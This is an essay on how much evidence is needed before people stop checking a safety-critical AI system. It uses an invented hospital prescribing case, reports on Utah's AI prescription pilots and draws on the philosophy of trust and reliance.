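# What Information Is Needed to Justify Trust in Safety-Critical AI Systems

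## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to discuss it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or severe damage. Pacemakers, railway signals and airliner flight controls are long-standing examples, and AI systems are now taking on the same kind of work, including prescribing medicines. Anyone who uses such a system must decide how much they need to know about it before they stop checking what it does. Philosophers approach that decision by studying trust between people, which usually forms on incomplete information, while safety engineers approach it through certification, which requires the maker to show that a machine is fit for its job. The two groups tend to give different answers, and there is also disagreement within each group.

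### The prescribing case

Suppose a hospital's board is considering whether to let an AI system issue prescriptions without a doctor checking them. The hospital has tried the system for a month, with doctors signing every prescription before it went to the pharmacy. The trial went smoothly, and no patient was harmed. One board member would approve the plan now, arguing that the maker has a good reputation and the trial confirms it. An engineer on the board asks how many prescriptions the system wrote, how many were wrong, and how serious the errors were, but nobody kept a record.

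The hospital is invented, but Utah has come close to the case. The state's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials waive laws for promising AI products, and since January 2026 it has allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions by chatbot (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). Another company, Nolla Health, has a pilot for first prescriptions of acne treatments applied to the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them later, daily at first and then by weekly sample. Hospitals that have signed on to the state's experiment include Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

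In most of life, people would accept the board member's reasoning without question. Parents choose a babysitter because a neighbour recommends her and a month of evenings has gone well. An accountant accepts a colleague's word that she has checked the figures. Interpersonal trust, meaning trust between people, commonly rests on about this much evidence, and anyone who insisted on more would get little done. Such trust is usually limited to a particular task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after a daughter.

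A child's life is at stake with a babysitter too, so high stakes alone cannot explain why a month's experience and a good reputation satisfy the parents but not the engineer. Perhaps the parents also rely on a lifetime of dealing with people, which has taught them roughly how people go wrong. Scale probably matters as well. A babysitter's mistake affects one household, while a prescribing system that mishandles some combination of drugs may do so for every patient who takes them.

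### Trust, reliance and kinds of evidence

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever one's attitude to it. Reliance does not require much confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the philosopher Richard Holton's view that a person who relies on something happening needs only to plan on it, and may still have doubts. If the hospital sent the prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, it would be relying on the system even if half the board had misgivings.

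Trust is reliance plus a further attitude, but philosophers dispute what that attitude is. Some say it is an expectation of goodwill, others a readiness to stop checking. On the second view, the board would come closest to trusting the system if it cancelled the doctors' reviews because it no longer felt any need for them. Whether anyone can sensibly take such an attitude to a machine is a separate question.

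Trust is an attitude the board holds toward the system, and trustworthiness is the set of properties in the system that make this trust well placed, such as choosing the right dose as dependably for a patient with failing kidneys as for a healthy one. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found that software engineering papers rarely define trust, and that some measure it by how often programmers accept what an AI assistant writes. They note that people also accept output because they are short of time. A hospital that counted how many of the system's prescriptions its doctors signed to measure trust would have the same problem, since a busy doctor may sign a poor one.

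The engineer is asking for direct evidence, meaning observations of the system performing the task, in tests or in use. The hospital could get some by running the system on past patients whose correct treatment is already known, or by reviewing the month's prescriptions one at a time. The board member is offering partial information, which bears on performance without measuring it, such as the maker's good reputation and its wish to avoid lawsuits. The smooth month is also partial information, though it would have provided direct evidence if somebody had recorded the doctors' corrections.

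Expert-validated evidence is evidence that a qualified person has checked, ideally someone independent of the maker. The engineer's tally would qualify if a clinical pharmacist with no tie to the company went through it and confirmed it. Direct evidence often lacks this check. Doctronic tells the public that human doctors agreed with its system 97% of the time and that no patient suffered an adverse event. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that both claims come from the company and that the state has only recently begun to review them, with ten volunteer clinicians. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that patients made between January and September, so its record is much smaller than the number of requests suggests. Among the renewals that physicians have reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Calculating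 a failure rate requires dividing that count by the number of renewals reviewed. A hospital also can't tell from the 97% agreement figure whether the other 3% were minor disagreements or dangerous errors.

Experts can also review a programme's design rather than its performance. Before Utah approved the Nolla pilot, practising physicians and dermatologists from outside the company reviewed the programme's design, as ASCO AI in Oncology notes. A review like this can find that the plan is sound, but it does not show that the system prescribes correctly in practice. People can also disagree about who is qualified to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a board of five AI specialists oversees the Doctronic programme and that none of them is a doctor.

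### Good grounds and good luck

Trust is justified when it is held on good grounds, whether or not it turns out well. The mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the classic argument for separating grounds from outcome in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). He imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and lets her sail full of passengers. Clifford argued that even if the ship came home safely, on that voyage and many later ones, the owner would be no less guilty and "would only have been not found out". The Prindle Institute (2020), an American ethics centre, also reads the owner in this case as merely lucky.

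Clifford also considered a shipowner who feels certain that his ship is sound but still thinks he has a duty to have it examined before trusting so many lives to it. This owner separates what he believes from what he may do. Board members can likewise keep their opinion of the maker and still owe the patients an inspection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "well-grounded" when its object is trustworthy, and "justified" when the trust is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it. Trust can have either property without the other. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a person who reads excellent reports of a system's performance without knowing that they are forged. That person can be justified in trusting a system that does not deserve it. A person who trusts a good system because of a correct guess has well-grounded trust without justification.

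Even well-grounded trust can end badly, because a system that errs once in a million prescriptions will eventually err if it serves enough patients. The board should therefore be wary of judging its decision by the results. If it approves the system because of the maker's reputation and a year passes without a death, the original approval is still unjustified. The year does give the board new evidence for its next decision, provided someone recorded the outcomes.

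### The two answers

The engineer's answer is that high stakes require sufficient evidence, and that the maker has to supply it. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) treats software as "guilty until proven innocent". It argues that physical behaviour is largely continuous, so a few measurements of a physical product can support conclusions about the conditions between them. Software behaviour need not be continuous, so limited testing can rarely show how a program will behave under all conditions. The report predates today's AI systems. Tests on a well-chosen sample of patients may support somewhat wider conclusions about a trained model than limited testing does about a conventional program, but only for patients like those in the sample.

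The committee's argument also applies to a developer's reputation. Developers seldom build the same program twice, so evidence about one system rarely reveals much about another, and even an organisation with the best process "can produce seriously flawed software", in the National Research Council's words. The committee still gave reputation some weight, because sellers maintain some minimum quality to protect future sales. But a buyer who can inspect explicit claims and the evidence for them is better placed than one who has to infer quality from a brand.

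This side also has a moral argument, which is that the board members are not risking their own lives, and most of the patients who carry the risk will never have heard of the maker. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) used similar reasoning when it asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot programme, which the state refused to do. The Licensing Board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and it insisted that people with medical backgrounds review such proposals before patients use them.

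The opposed answer is that all trust goes beyond the evidence for it, including the trust that engineering depends on. To accept a measured failure rate, the board has to trust the people who chose the test patients and wrote the software that logged the results. It also has to assume that next year's patients will resemble last year's. It could look into each of these, but only by taking the word of more people. The hospital already lets its doctors prescribe, probably without ever having asked any of them for a measured failure rate.

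Annette Baier, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of trust, held that trust is everywhere and that people's reasons for it are often too many and too subtle to list. Paul Faulkner, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes further and says that trust "need not be based on evidence"; he sees a tension between acting on trust and acting on evidence. Parents who lend a teenager the car in the hope that their trust will make the teenager more responsible are deliberately trusting beyond what the evidence supports. Victoria McGeer argues that this can be rational because the parents' hope may help bring about the conduct they hope for, but her argument requires that the person trusted can respond to the trust.

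Engineers have supplied some of the best support for the view that trust in a system depends partly on trust in the people who build it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, said in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added, as Baltes and colleagues recall, that no amount of scrutiny of the source code would help. He demonstrated this with a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. A doctored compiler can plant a back door that doesn't appear in any source code a reviewer would read. The National Academies committee insisted on proof, but it also complained of a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how well development methods work, and thought it likely that aviation software owes its excellent record largely to the industry's safety culture.

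This regress is real, but it does not fully support the board member's position. The board must leave something unchecked, but that does not justify leaving the month's prescriptions unchecked when a pharmacist could review them at modest cost. The engineer's position is also incomplete, because a demand for "sufficient" evidence means little until someone specifies how much is sufficient and whose judgment will count. Some of the doctors and researchers watching Utah have proposed a standard between the two positions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet requirements as rigorous as the years of testing and training that doctors undergo. Such requirements involve a great deal of evidence, though hardly any of it takes the form of a failure rate.

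Both answers have supporters among philosophers and among engineers. Among philosophers, Russell Hardin describes rational trust as a rough estimate of a person's trustworthiness that one corrects as evidence comes in, and Elizabeth Fricker asks for good reasons to trust, particularly when something important is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts both with Baier and McGeer. Among engineers, Thompson's lecture and the committee's "guilty until proven innocent" support opposite answers, though the committee's remarks on culture slightly favour Thompson's.

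In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, the computer scientist Asieh Salehi Fathabadi describes how this difference in tendency still affects robotics. One group of researchers writes mathematical proofs that robots are safe, in notation a hospital administrator cannot read. Another studies how people come to trust robots, usually without the rigour that life-and-death uses require. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, traces the dispute over "trustworthy AI" to conflicting worldviews, including one that treats trust as something to measure and another that treats it as a social contract. This only partly explains the hospital case, because the board member and the engineer could share a worldview and still disagree about how much one uncounted month matters.

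The board must first decide whether the maker is asking for its trust or only its reliance, and which of the inferences that work well for judging people also hold for a machine. It must then define "safe", decide how strong the proof must be given the stakes, and work out how much testing would provide that proof and what design, past use and explanations can add. Next, it must assemble the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is fit for its stated use, which it can check for gaps. After that, it must judge the experts and companies behind the evidence, decide whether to start with limited use, and revise its judgement as the prescriptions go out.

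## Deciding whether trust or only reliance is in question

Before gathering evidence, the board should decide whether it is considering trusting the prescribing system or only relying on it, because the answer determines which evidence it needs. To rely on the system, the board needs to know how often the system errs, how badly, and with which patients. To trust it, the board would also need to know about motives, on some accounts, or whether it can safely stop checking the system, on others. Several philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine at all, in which case the board needs only the information required for reliance.

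Trust and reliance also differ in the reasons that can justify them. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* describes the puzzle that people rely on things for practical reasons, but trust does not respond to practical reasons in the same way. A shortage of doctors could be a good reason for the hospital to rely on a system it doubts, but it is no reason to think better of the system. A board that confuses trust with reliance may think better of the system because the hospital needs it.

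### Accounts that require a will

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting someone, which means depending on their goodwill toward you, from merely relying on them, which may mean depending on that person's habits, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can do both at once, as when customers rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves and also trust him to want them unharmed.

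For Baier, reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The board can't apply this test to the prescribing system, which has no goodwill, but it can apply it to the company that makes it. Baier's shopkeeper wants his customers unharmed "at least as long as" this does not get in the way of his profits, so the board would learn most from cases where safety and profit conflicted. It would want to know whether the company has ever delayed a release over a safety doubt, or reported an error that nobody outside had noticed.

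Baier also treats trust as entrusting someone with a particular thing and leaving them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it, because nobody entrusted him with decorating. Baier thinks normal people pick up the cues that mark such limits, but the board shouldn't assume that software will. If the hospital wants the system to renew prescriptions but never change a dose, it has to write that limit down and test whether the system keeps to it.

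*Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel, 2011) quotes two philosophers who use machines as their example of something people cannot trust. One of them, Richard Holton, held in 1994 that trusting someone means relying on them with a readiness to feel betrayed if they fail, whereas we are only disappointed when a machine fails. He thought this readiness to feel betrayed was part of the "participant stance", in which people also praise, blame and hold one another responsible.

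On Holton's account, the board would learn almost nothing from a month of prescriptions about whether trust is the right attitude. It would need to ask who has made a commitment to the hospital that they could betray. A program does not betray anyone by misreading a laboratory result, but a company does if it hides a fault it promised to disclose. Katherine Hawley's later account leads to the same question, since she takes trust to be reliance on someone to keep a commitment. The board would read the contract to see what the company has committed to, and find out which named people answer for those commitments.

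The other philosopher, Karen Jones, wrote in 1996 that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". In her view, her old car was reliable but not trustworthy, because only things with wills can be trusted. For Jones, trusting a person means being optimistic about her goodwill and confidently expecting her to respond well to knowing that someone depends on her. The board would therefore have to find out whether the thing it depends on responds to being depended on.

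A pharmacist who learns that no doctor will review her work may slow down and check it twice, but a program will ordinarily process the same patient record in the same way whether or not a doctor reviews the result. If the hospital stops reviewing the program's results, it loses a safeguard and gets no extra care in return. A maker could build a system that behaves more cautiously when nobody is reviewing it, but the board would then have to test whether that works, and such a test measures reliability.

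### Accounts that extend to objects

Climbers say they trust a rope, and earthquake survivors say the ground betrayed them. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen takes this way of speaking seriously. Nguyen accepts that people can place one kind of trust only in agents, but argues for a second kind, which is to stop questioning whether something will do its job. Someone who trusts in this way is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will perform and to brush aside questions about that acceptance, though strong enough evidence can still make them question it.

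Trust does not always follow the evidence. Beginning climbers may know that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use and still be unable to stop worrying. One trainer has them jump off the wall over and over until they are bored and stop thinking about the rope. After a head-on car crash, Nguyen thought no worse of other drivers and relied on them as much as before, but could not stop watching them. Nguyen worries more about the opposite case, the "technologically gullible" person who builds each new device into daily life without asking what it will change.

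This account fits the board's decision closely, because cancelling the doctors' reviews means no longer questioning each prescription. It also changes what the board needs to know. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know whether the rope is still sound after everything that has happened to it, not whether the manufacturer meant well. The board would similarly need the record of the version it is about to use. This is harder with software than with rope because, as Nguyen observes of Google Search, the maker can change how a product works without its users knowing. The board must find out when the company changes the system, whether the company will tell the hospital, and how much of the old record still applies afterwards.

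Nguyen does not think people should question everything, since nobody has the time or attention for it. In one of Nguyen's examples, a memory researcher studies how often human memory fails and still acts on her own memory of what she ate for breakfast. She questions memory in general but accepts each memory as it comes. This suggests that ward staff could trust the system in Nguyen's sense while the hospital still checks it. The staff could act on each prescription as it arrives while a pharmacist elsewhere in the hospital reviews a sample and tracks the error rate.

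Nickel gives a different argument for trust in objects, based on the anger people feel at a car that won't start. Merely predicting that the car would probably start cannot explain this anger, because a failed prediction gives grounds for surprise or curiosity. Nickel also doesn't think the anger is always aimed at the manufacturer, because a driver who turns the key is relying on the ignition itself to fire, rather than on anyone at the manufacturer to make it fire. Nickel concludes that the driver feels entitled to the car's performance, in the sense that the car is *supposed* to start. A gambler doesn't feel this way about a coin that lands tails, but might about a coin that a vending machine rejects.

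To justify trust in the system, the board needs reason to believe both that it is likely enough to perform that relying on it is worthwhile, and that the hospital is entitled to that performance. To establish entitlement, the board needs to consult the maker's description of what the system is for. If the company offers it for renewing existing prescriptions and the hospital uses it to start new ones, the hospital is not entitled to that performance, however well the system has done so far.

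Nickel names two kinds of evidence that ordinary users can understand without handling probabilities. One is evidence that the maker will face penalties or lose reputation if the product fails. The other is evidence that independent parties who share the user's values have staked their own reputations on it. The engineer on the board would call both partial information, and would be partly right, because neither measures the system's errors. Nickel's proposal suits patients better than boards, because a patient can't audit a prescribing system and may reasonably go by an independent certificate, while a hospital can pay a pharmacist to count the system's errors.

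Nickel gives another reason not to infer trust from use. One study of electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates suggested that perhaps the clearest sign of voters' trust was that the authorities received no requests for a recount. Nickel replies that people who can hardly avoid a system may only be tolerating it. The same may be true of patients who collect machine-written prescriptions because the hospital offers nothing else.

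### Whether trusting an AI system is a category mistake

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) applies to medicine the accounts of trust that require a will, and concludes that patients can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. The argument starts from two cases of reliance, only the second of which involves trust. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again. A man in chronic pain goes to the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years, confident that she will help.

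Hatherley considers two explanations of how trust differs from reliance, and under both, an AI system cannot be trusted. The first is that trust requires the other person to care about one's interests, and an AI system has no motives. Russell Hardin, whose view of trust is otherwise close to the engineer's, said that he would not "in our usual sense" trust an automaton, even one programmed to serve his interests. The second is that trust creates an obligation. Trusting a doctor places a duty on her, and people can blame her if she neglects it. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, it makes no sense to blame the system, so people look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that speaking of trusting an AI system is like speaking of trusting the sun to rise.

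The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reconstruct the argument from two premises: a thing is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps moral obligations toward the truster, and AI systems meet none of these conditions. The conclusion is that AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as numbers are neither red nor blue.

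They accept the second premise for current systems but reject the first because it treats trust between people as the model for every other kind. In their view, trust in AI is a separate notion that shares a core with trust in people. Both start from reliability and also require something ethical, which is goodwill or a sense of duty in people and features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy in AI systems. In both, the ethical part gives a vulnerable person some assurance in a risky situation, as when someone climbs a rickety ladder that a colleague is holding.

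Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such programs have matched or beaten doctors in testing, yet some perform significantly worse on dark skin. Zanotti and colleagues take this to show that reliability is not enough. The engineer could fairly reply that a program which misses cancers in dark-skinned patients is unreliable for those patients, and that the testers erred by reporting an average. That reply works less well for the rest of Zanotti and colleagues' list, because a system could be accurate for every group even if nobody could explain its decisions or take responsibility for its mistakes. They therefore add questions for the board to ask: how the system performs for each group of patients, how far anyone can reconstruct its reasons, and who is responsible when it errs.

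They are less convincing on why these questions must be framed in terms of trust. They object that widening the notion of reliance to include ethical requirements would leave out risk and vulnerability, but a parachutist who merely relies on a parachute is exposed to both. They also fear that people would come to treat ethics as a design problem and lose sight of human responsibility. However, they anticipate the same objection to calling machines trustworthy, and they offer no evidence about which vocabulary does more harm.

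Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, disputes the premise that Zanotti and colleagues leave unchallenged. On this view, AI systems have "derived" intentionality, meaning that their states are about things in the world because people designed and use them for a purpose. That may be so, but it gives the board nothing new to examine. If the system's purposes come from its designers, the board would learn about them by asking what the designers were trying to achieve and whether the system does it.

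The disagreement is partly about the word "trust". In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner accepts a "predictive sense" in which people trust ice to hold their weight, meaning only that they rely on it and believe that it will hold. If the ice breaks, they may be disappointed but they have not been betrayed. Hatherley could accept that the board can trust the prescribing system in this sense, since that requires only relying on the system and expecting it to perform well.

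Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, allow that trust in AI may be a conceptual mistake, but point to psychological evidence that people readily make it. In one experiment, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Hatherley's claim concerns what people can sensibly trust, so this evidence doesn't refute it. But it makes Hatherley's worry more pressing, because patients who treat a prescribing system as something that could mean well may expect from it the sort of care that only a person can give.

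Everett and colleagues also warn that people's reports of their own trust can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In a study across several cultures, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. So if doctors reported a healthy suspicion of the prescribing system in a staff survey, that would not establish that they were resisting its mistakes.

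### Autonomous weapons and the engineer's reply

So far the engineer can say that the board needs only reliance, and that a good enough forecast will support it. In *Trust but Verify*, Heather Roff and David Danks (2018) argue that no such forecast is available for some machines. They ask when soldiers could trust an autonomous weapon. They have in mind machines, probably of the near future, that select and attack targets without a human operator, recognise when the situation has changed, and make plans that extend beyond the immediate goal.

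Roff and Danks distinguish two kinds of trust. The first rests on predictability, where a soldier knows what something will do because it has behaved consistently in similar situations. The second rests on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions, which lets the soldier know why it acts and work out what it would do in a situation neither has met before. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides for a talk on the same argument, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because battle changes quickly and no training can cover everything that might happen.

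An autonomous weapon can adapt to new situations and do unexpected things in familiar ones, so soldiers cannot predict it as they predict a truck, and thin trust is impossible. They need thick trust but cannot form it, because armies buy and deploy weapons without giving soldiers a chance to learn why the machines act as they do. Those actions may not even have reasons that a human would recognise. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that greater autonomy reduces trust, at least for near-future weapons.

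They propose three remedies, which an army could combine. It could assign each weapon a specialist handler, as it does for military dogs. It could train the weapon together with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could change how it develops and buys weapons so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

Some people who work on military AI don't think soldiers need the thick kind of trust. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, defines trust as holding certain expectations of a system's behaviour without attributing intentions or morality to it. RUSI still says good performance is not enough, and calls for changes in training and command as well.

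The engineer's reply to Roff and Danks is to restrict the conditions of use until prediction suffices. Nickel quotes an engineering textbook that defines reliability as the probability of working without failure "under stated conditions for a stated period of time", so a claim of reliability doesn't have to cover every condition. If nobody can predict how a weapon will behave in a crowded city, the army can confine it to shooting down missiles over open sea. The hospital could confine its system to renewing a short list of drugs for adults whose kidney function is normal and recently measured, and send everyone else to a doctor. Utah's acne pilot is restricted in the same way, to treatments applied to the skin.

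This reply is strong where someone controls what reaches the system, as when a hospital can exclude patients who fall outside the system's limits. An army often lacks that control, because the enemy has strong reason to create situations for which the weapon was never tested. Lawyers tend to approach military AI as engineers do. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland observes that people who talk of trusting a system accept some uncertainty about what it will do, whereas lawyers usually ask how humans can keep control of it.

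Roff and Danks can answer in two ways. First, they can say that a weapon confined in this way is no longer the kind they were discussing. That is true, and it means the engineer accepts their argument about machines that must cope with anything, but avoids it by not using such a machine. Second, they can say that their weapons may do something new even in a familiar setting, so narrowing the setting does not make each action predictable. This matters a great deal to soldiers, who must coordinate with the machine from moment to moment. The hospital doesn't have to predict each prescription, as long as it knows how often the system writes a harmful one for the kind of patients it accepts.

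The reply fails in hospitals when a case falls outside the limits and nobody notices. A patient's record may omit a drug that she buys without a prescription, or show a kidney test from before her illness. The system then treats her as an ordinary case. Someone who understood why the system chooses its doses might foresee such a mistake before it appeared in the figures. That is a reason to want some of what Roff and Danks ask for, even in a narrow programme.

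Even with their remedies, the hospital would still have to gather evidence. A dog handler learns what a dog is like by watching it for months. A pharmacist who worked with the prescribing system every day would also gather direct evidence, informally, of how it behaves. Thick trust would require the board to know more about the system than reliance does, so the board member who wants to approve the plan on the maker's reputation cannot appeal to thick trust.

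### What the choice changes in practice

On these arguments, the board should treat the prescribing system as something it relies on, and ask about trust only for the people behind it. It can judge the company's goodwill and promises from the company's conduct and contract. For questions about the system, it needs someone who can count the system's errors and check its limits. An honest company can build a poor system, so evidence of the company's honesty does not show that the system is reliable.

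The choice also affects what the hospital tells its patients. If Hatherley is right, the hospital should not invite them to trust the system as they trust their doctor. It could tell them what the system does and how often it has been wrong. It could also name a clinician who is responsible for each prescription, because a clinician can owe the patient a duty and the system cannot.

Whether doctors should keep checking the system is a separate decision. A board that speaks only of reliance may still let its doctors drift into Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, because busy people stop checking things that usually work. The hospital should either make sure that doctors have time to check or decide openly that they should stop and arrange for someone else to monitor the system.

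Whichever account of trust the board prefers, it still needs to know how well the system prescribes. Zanotti and colleagues note that people who are sure of someone's goodwill may still decline to trust that person with a task if they have no good reason to think the person capable of it. Nickel's account requires that the performance be likely enough to be worth relying on, and Nguyen's climber still needs a sound rope. The board therefore has to go back to the month of prescriptions that nobody counted. No account of trust specifies how low the error rate must be before the doctors can stop signing.

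## Checking which inferences about people hold for machines

Suppose the hospital had taken on a temporary pharmacist instead of a prescribing system. She is qualified, a former employer speaks well of her, and her first month goes smoothly. Most hospitals would then stop supervising her closely, and few people would call that reckless, even though her mistakes could kill someone. The board member who wants to approve the system has much the same evidence about it. If that evidence justifies less confidence in the system than in the pharmacist, the reason must be what the board already knows about people.

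### Why a short record can be enough with people

A month of careful work is weak evidence about any one future prescription but better evidence about the pharmacist's habits, which tend to last. If she double-checks doses in March, she will probably do so in April, including for drugs that never came up in March. People start using records this way early in life. Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, cites findings that very young children track how reliable informants have been, even when they have a deep bond with them.

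The pharmacist also has a motive to do well. Russell Hardin described trust as "encapsulated interest": one person trusts another because she thinks he wants their relationship to continue and so has his own interest in looking after her interests. Pope explains that it is not enough for interests to coincide. Two passengers on a ferry both want it to stay afloat, but neither is looking after the other. The pharmacist wants the hospital to renew her contract, so the hospital's interest in correct doses becomes partly her own. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, treats long acquaintance as only one source of the knowledge behind trust, so the relationship need not be an old one.

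The pharmacist could also lose her licence and her colleagues' respect if she made a serious error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists knowledge of such social constraints as a possible reason to think someone trustworthy. It also reports Philip Pettit's suggestion that people live up to trust because it shows that others esteem them, and they want to keep that esteem. However, Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, repeats Hardin's point that someone who holds a gun to another person's head is too certain of what the other will do to need trust. This doesn't matter to a board that only wants to rely on the pharmacist, because it can still predict her behaviour from her fear of the consequences.

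Finally, the pharmacist is like the people judging her, which helps them infer how she would handle situations they haven't tested. Driving examiners make the same kind of inference. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour on ordinary roads, and no child in a costume steps into the road during the test. The examiner can still reasonably pass the learner, because anyone who sees and thinks well enough to get through the test will also recognise a child in a costume as a child. The test covers only a small part of driving, and the examiner infers the rest from a lifetime among people. Similarly, everyone assumes the pharmacist would notice if a record gave a two-year-old's weight as 60 kilograms, although nobody tests her on this.

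The hospital's confidence in the pharmacist probably depends more on her likeness to other people than the board realises, because the board relies on that likeness for everything nobody thought to test. Her habits, interests and fear make it likely that she will try, and her likeness to others lets the board guess where she will succeed.

### Whether trust needs positive evidence at all

The board member could reply that this asks too much, since people trust without going through such a list. Philosophers have argued over that claim mainly when discussing testimony, which means believing something because someone says it. Their arguments fit the hospital quite well, because most of what the board knows about the system comes from its maker, and a prescription is itself a kind of statement that this drug at this dose suits this patient.

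David Hume and, more recently, Elizabeth Fricker hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the view as requiring that the hearer have reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable, and that she know of no decisive reason to distrust the speaker. If positive reasons were not required, people could justifiably believe a random blogger merely because they knew nothing against him. Fricker requires reasons that concern this speaker on this occasion, because a friend may be an excellent source on his new puppy and a poor one on politics.

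Critics reply that this makes justified belief too rare. A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. On that view, small children could hardly ever be justified in believing their parents, because they have not lived long enough to check.

Thomas Reid and Tyler Burge, by contrast, allow people to accept testimony by default. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives Burge's principle that a person may accept what someone presents as true, if she understands it, "unless there are stronger reasons not to". Burge argues that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source. The principle requires that taking people at their word be a reliable, though not infallible, route to truth in "normal conditions", which Graham interprets as the conditions in which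 humans acquired their grasp of language, through evolution and in childhood. Someone who unknowingly leaves those conditions and ends up among habitual liars is still entitled to believe them until she has reason for doubt.

Opponents of default acceptance use the example of a notebook dropped by passing aliens. It seems to be in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt or believe the report, and believing it seems irrational.

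Fluent text from a machine has something in common with that notebook. When people learned language, anything that spoke fluently was a person. The board knows that the prescribing system is not a person, so it cannot claim to have left normal conditions without noticing. But a patient who mistakes a chatbot for a pharmacist might, on Burge's view, be entitled to believe it, which is a good reason for the hospital to tell patients what they are talking to. Graham doubts Burge has shown that default acceptance follows from the nature of reason alone. If it depends instead on contingent facts about human social life, it extends to software even less readily. According to *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006), Burge's view also cannot adequately separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones, a distinction the board member needs when citing the maker's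 reputation.

Some philosophers go further and hold that trust properly resists evidence. Judith Baker observed in 1987 that someone who hears a trusted friend accused of wrongdoing tends to disbelieve the accusation without first weighing the evidence on each side. Keren, in *Trust and Belief* (2014), explains this by saying that trust gives people "preemptive" reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. People who trust someone see themselves as having a reason not to take precautions against her, and weighing the evidence is itself a precaution. A shop owner who switches on the security camera before leaving an employee alone with the till does not trust him, even if she thinks he is honest.

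This supports the board member less than it seems to, because Keren also holds that nobody can trust a person without believing her trustworthy. That belief needs grounds like any other. Keren's shop owner may stop watching her employee because she already has reason to think well of the employee, so her trust ends the inquiry only after she has evidence. The board member wants to end the inquiry before the hospital has begun one.

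In another of Keren's examples, two doctors examine the same patient separately and then compare notes. If they agree, each has more reason to trust the diagnosis. But nothing supports the diagnosis if each doctor just takes the other's word. A hospital system that renews prescriptions could easily produce the second situation. It would recommend a drug because the record shows that a doctor prescribed it last time, and the doctor would sign because the system recommended it.

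### What high stakes do to these arguments

High stakes do not refute default acceptance, because the fact that an error would kill someone is not evidence that the speaker is wrong. The board could therefore be entitled to believe the maker and still be obliged to check, like Clifford's second shipowner.

Keren's account has the same limit, which Keren acknowledges. Keren accepts that someone may confidently believe something and still reasonably take every precaution against being wrong, because so much depends on it. A person who does this is no longer trusting. So when the stakes are high enough, it may be right not to trust even someone who deserves trust. Keren does not present this as a criticism of that person, and the hospital need not be criticizing a company with a good reputation when it asks for the company's figures.

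Baker's example of the loyal friend is harder to apply to a hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is rational because the evidence supports it from trust that is rational because it serves some end. A patient in an emergency room may do well to trust the doctors simply because it keeps her calm, and a brother's trust may hold a family together. The hospital's board has no friendship with the maker to protect, and patients would suffer if its loyalty were mistaken.

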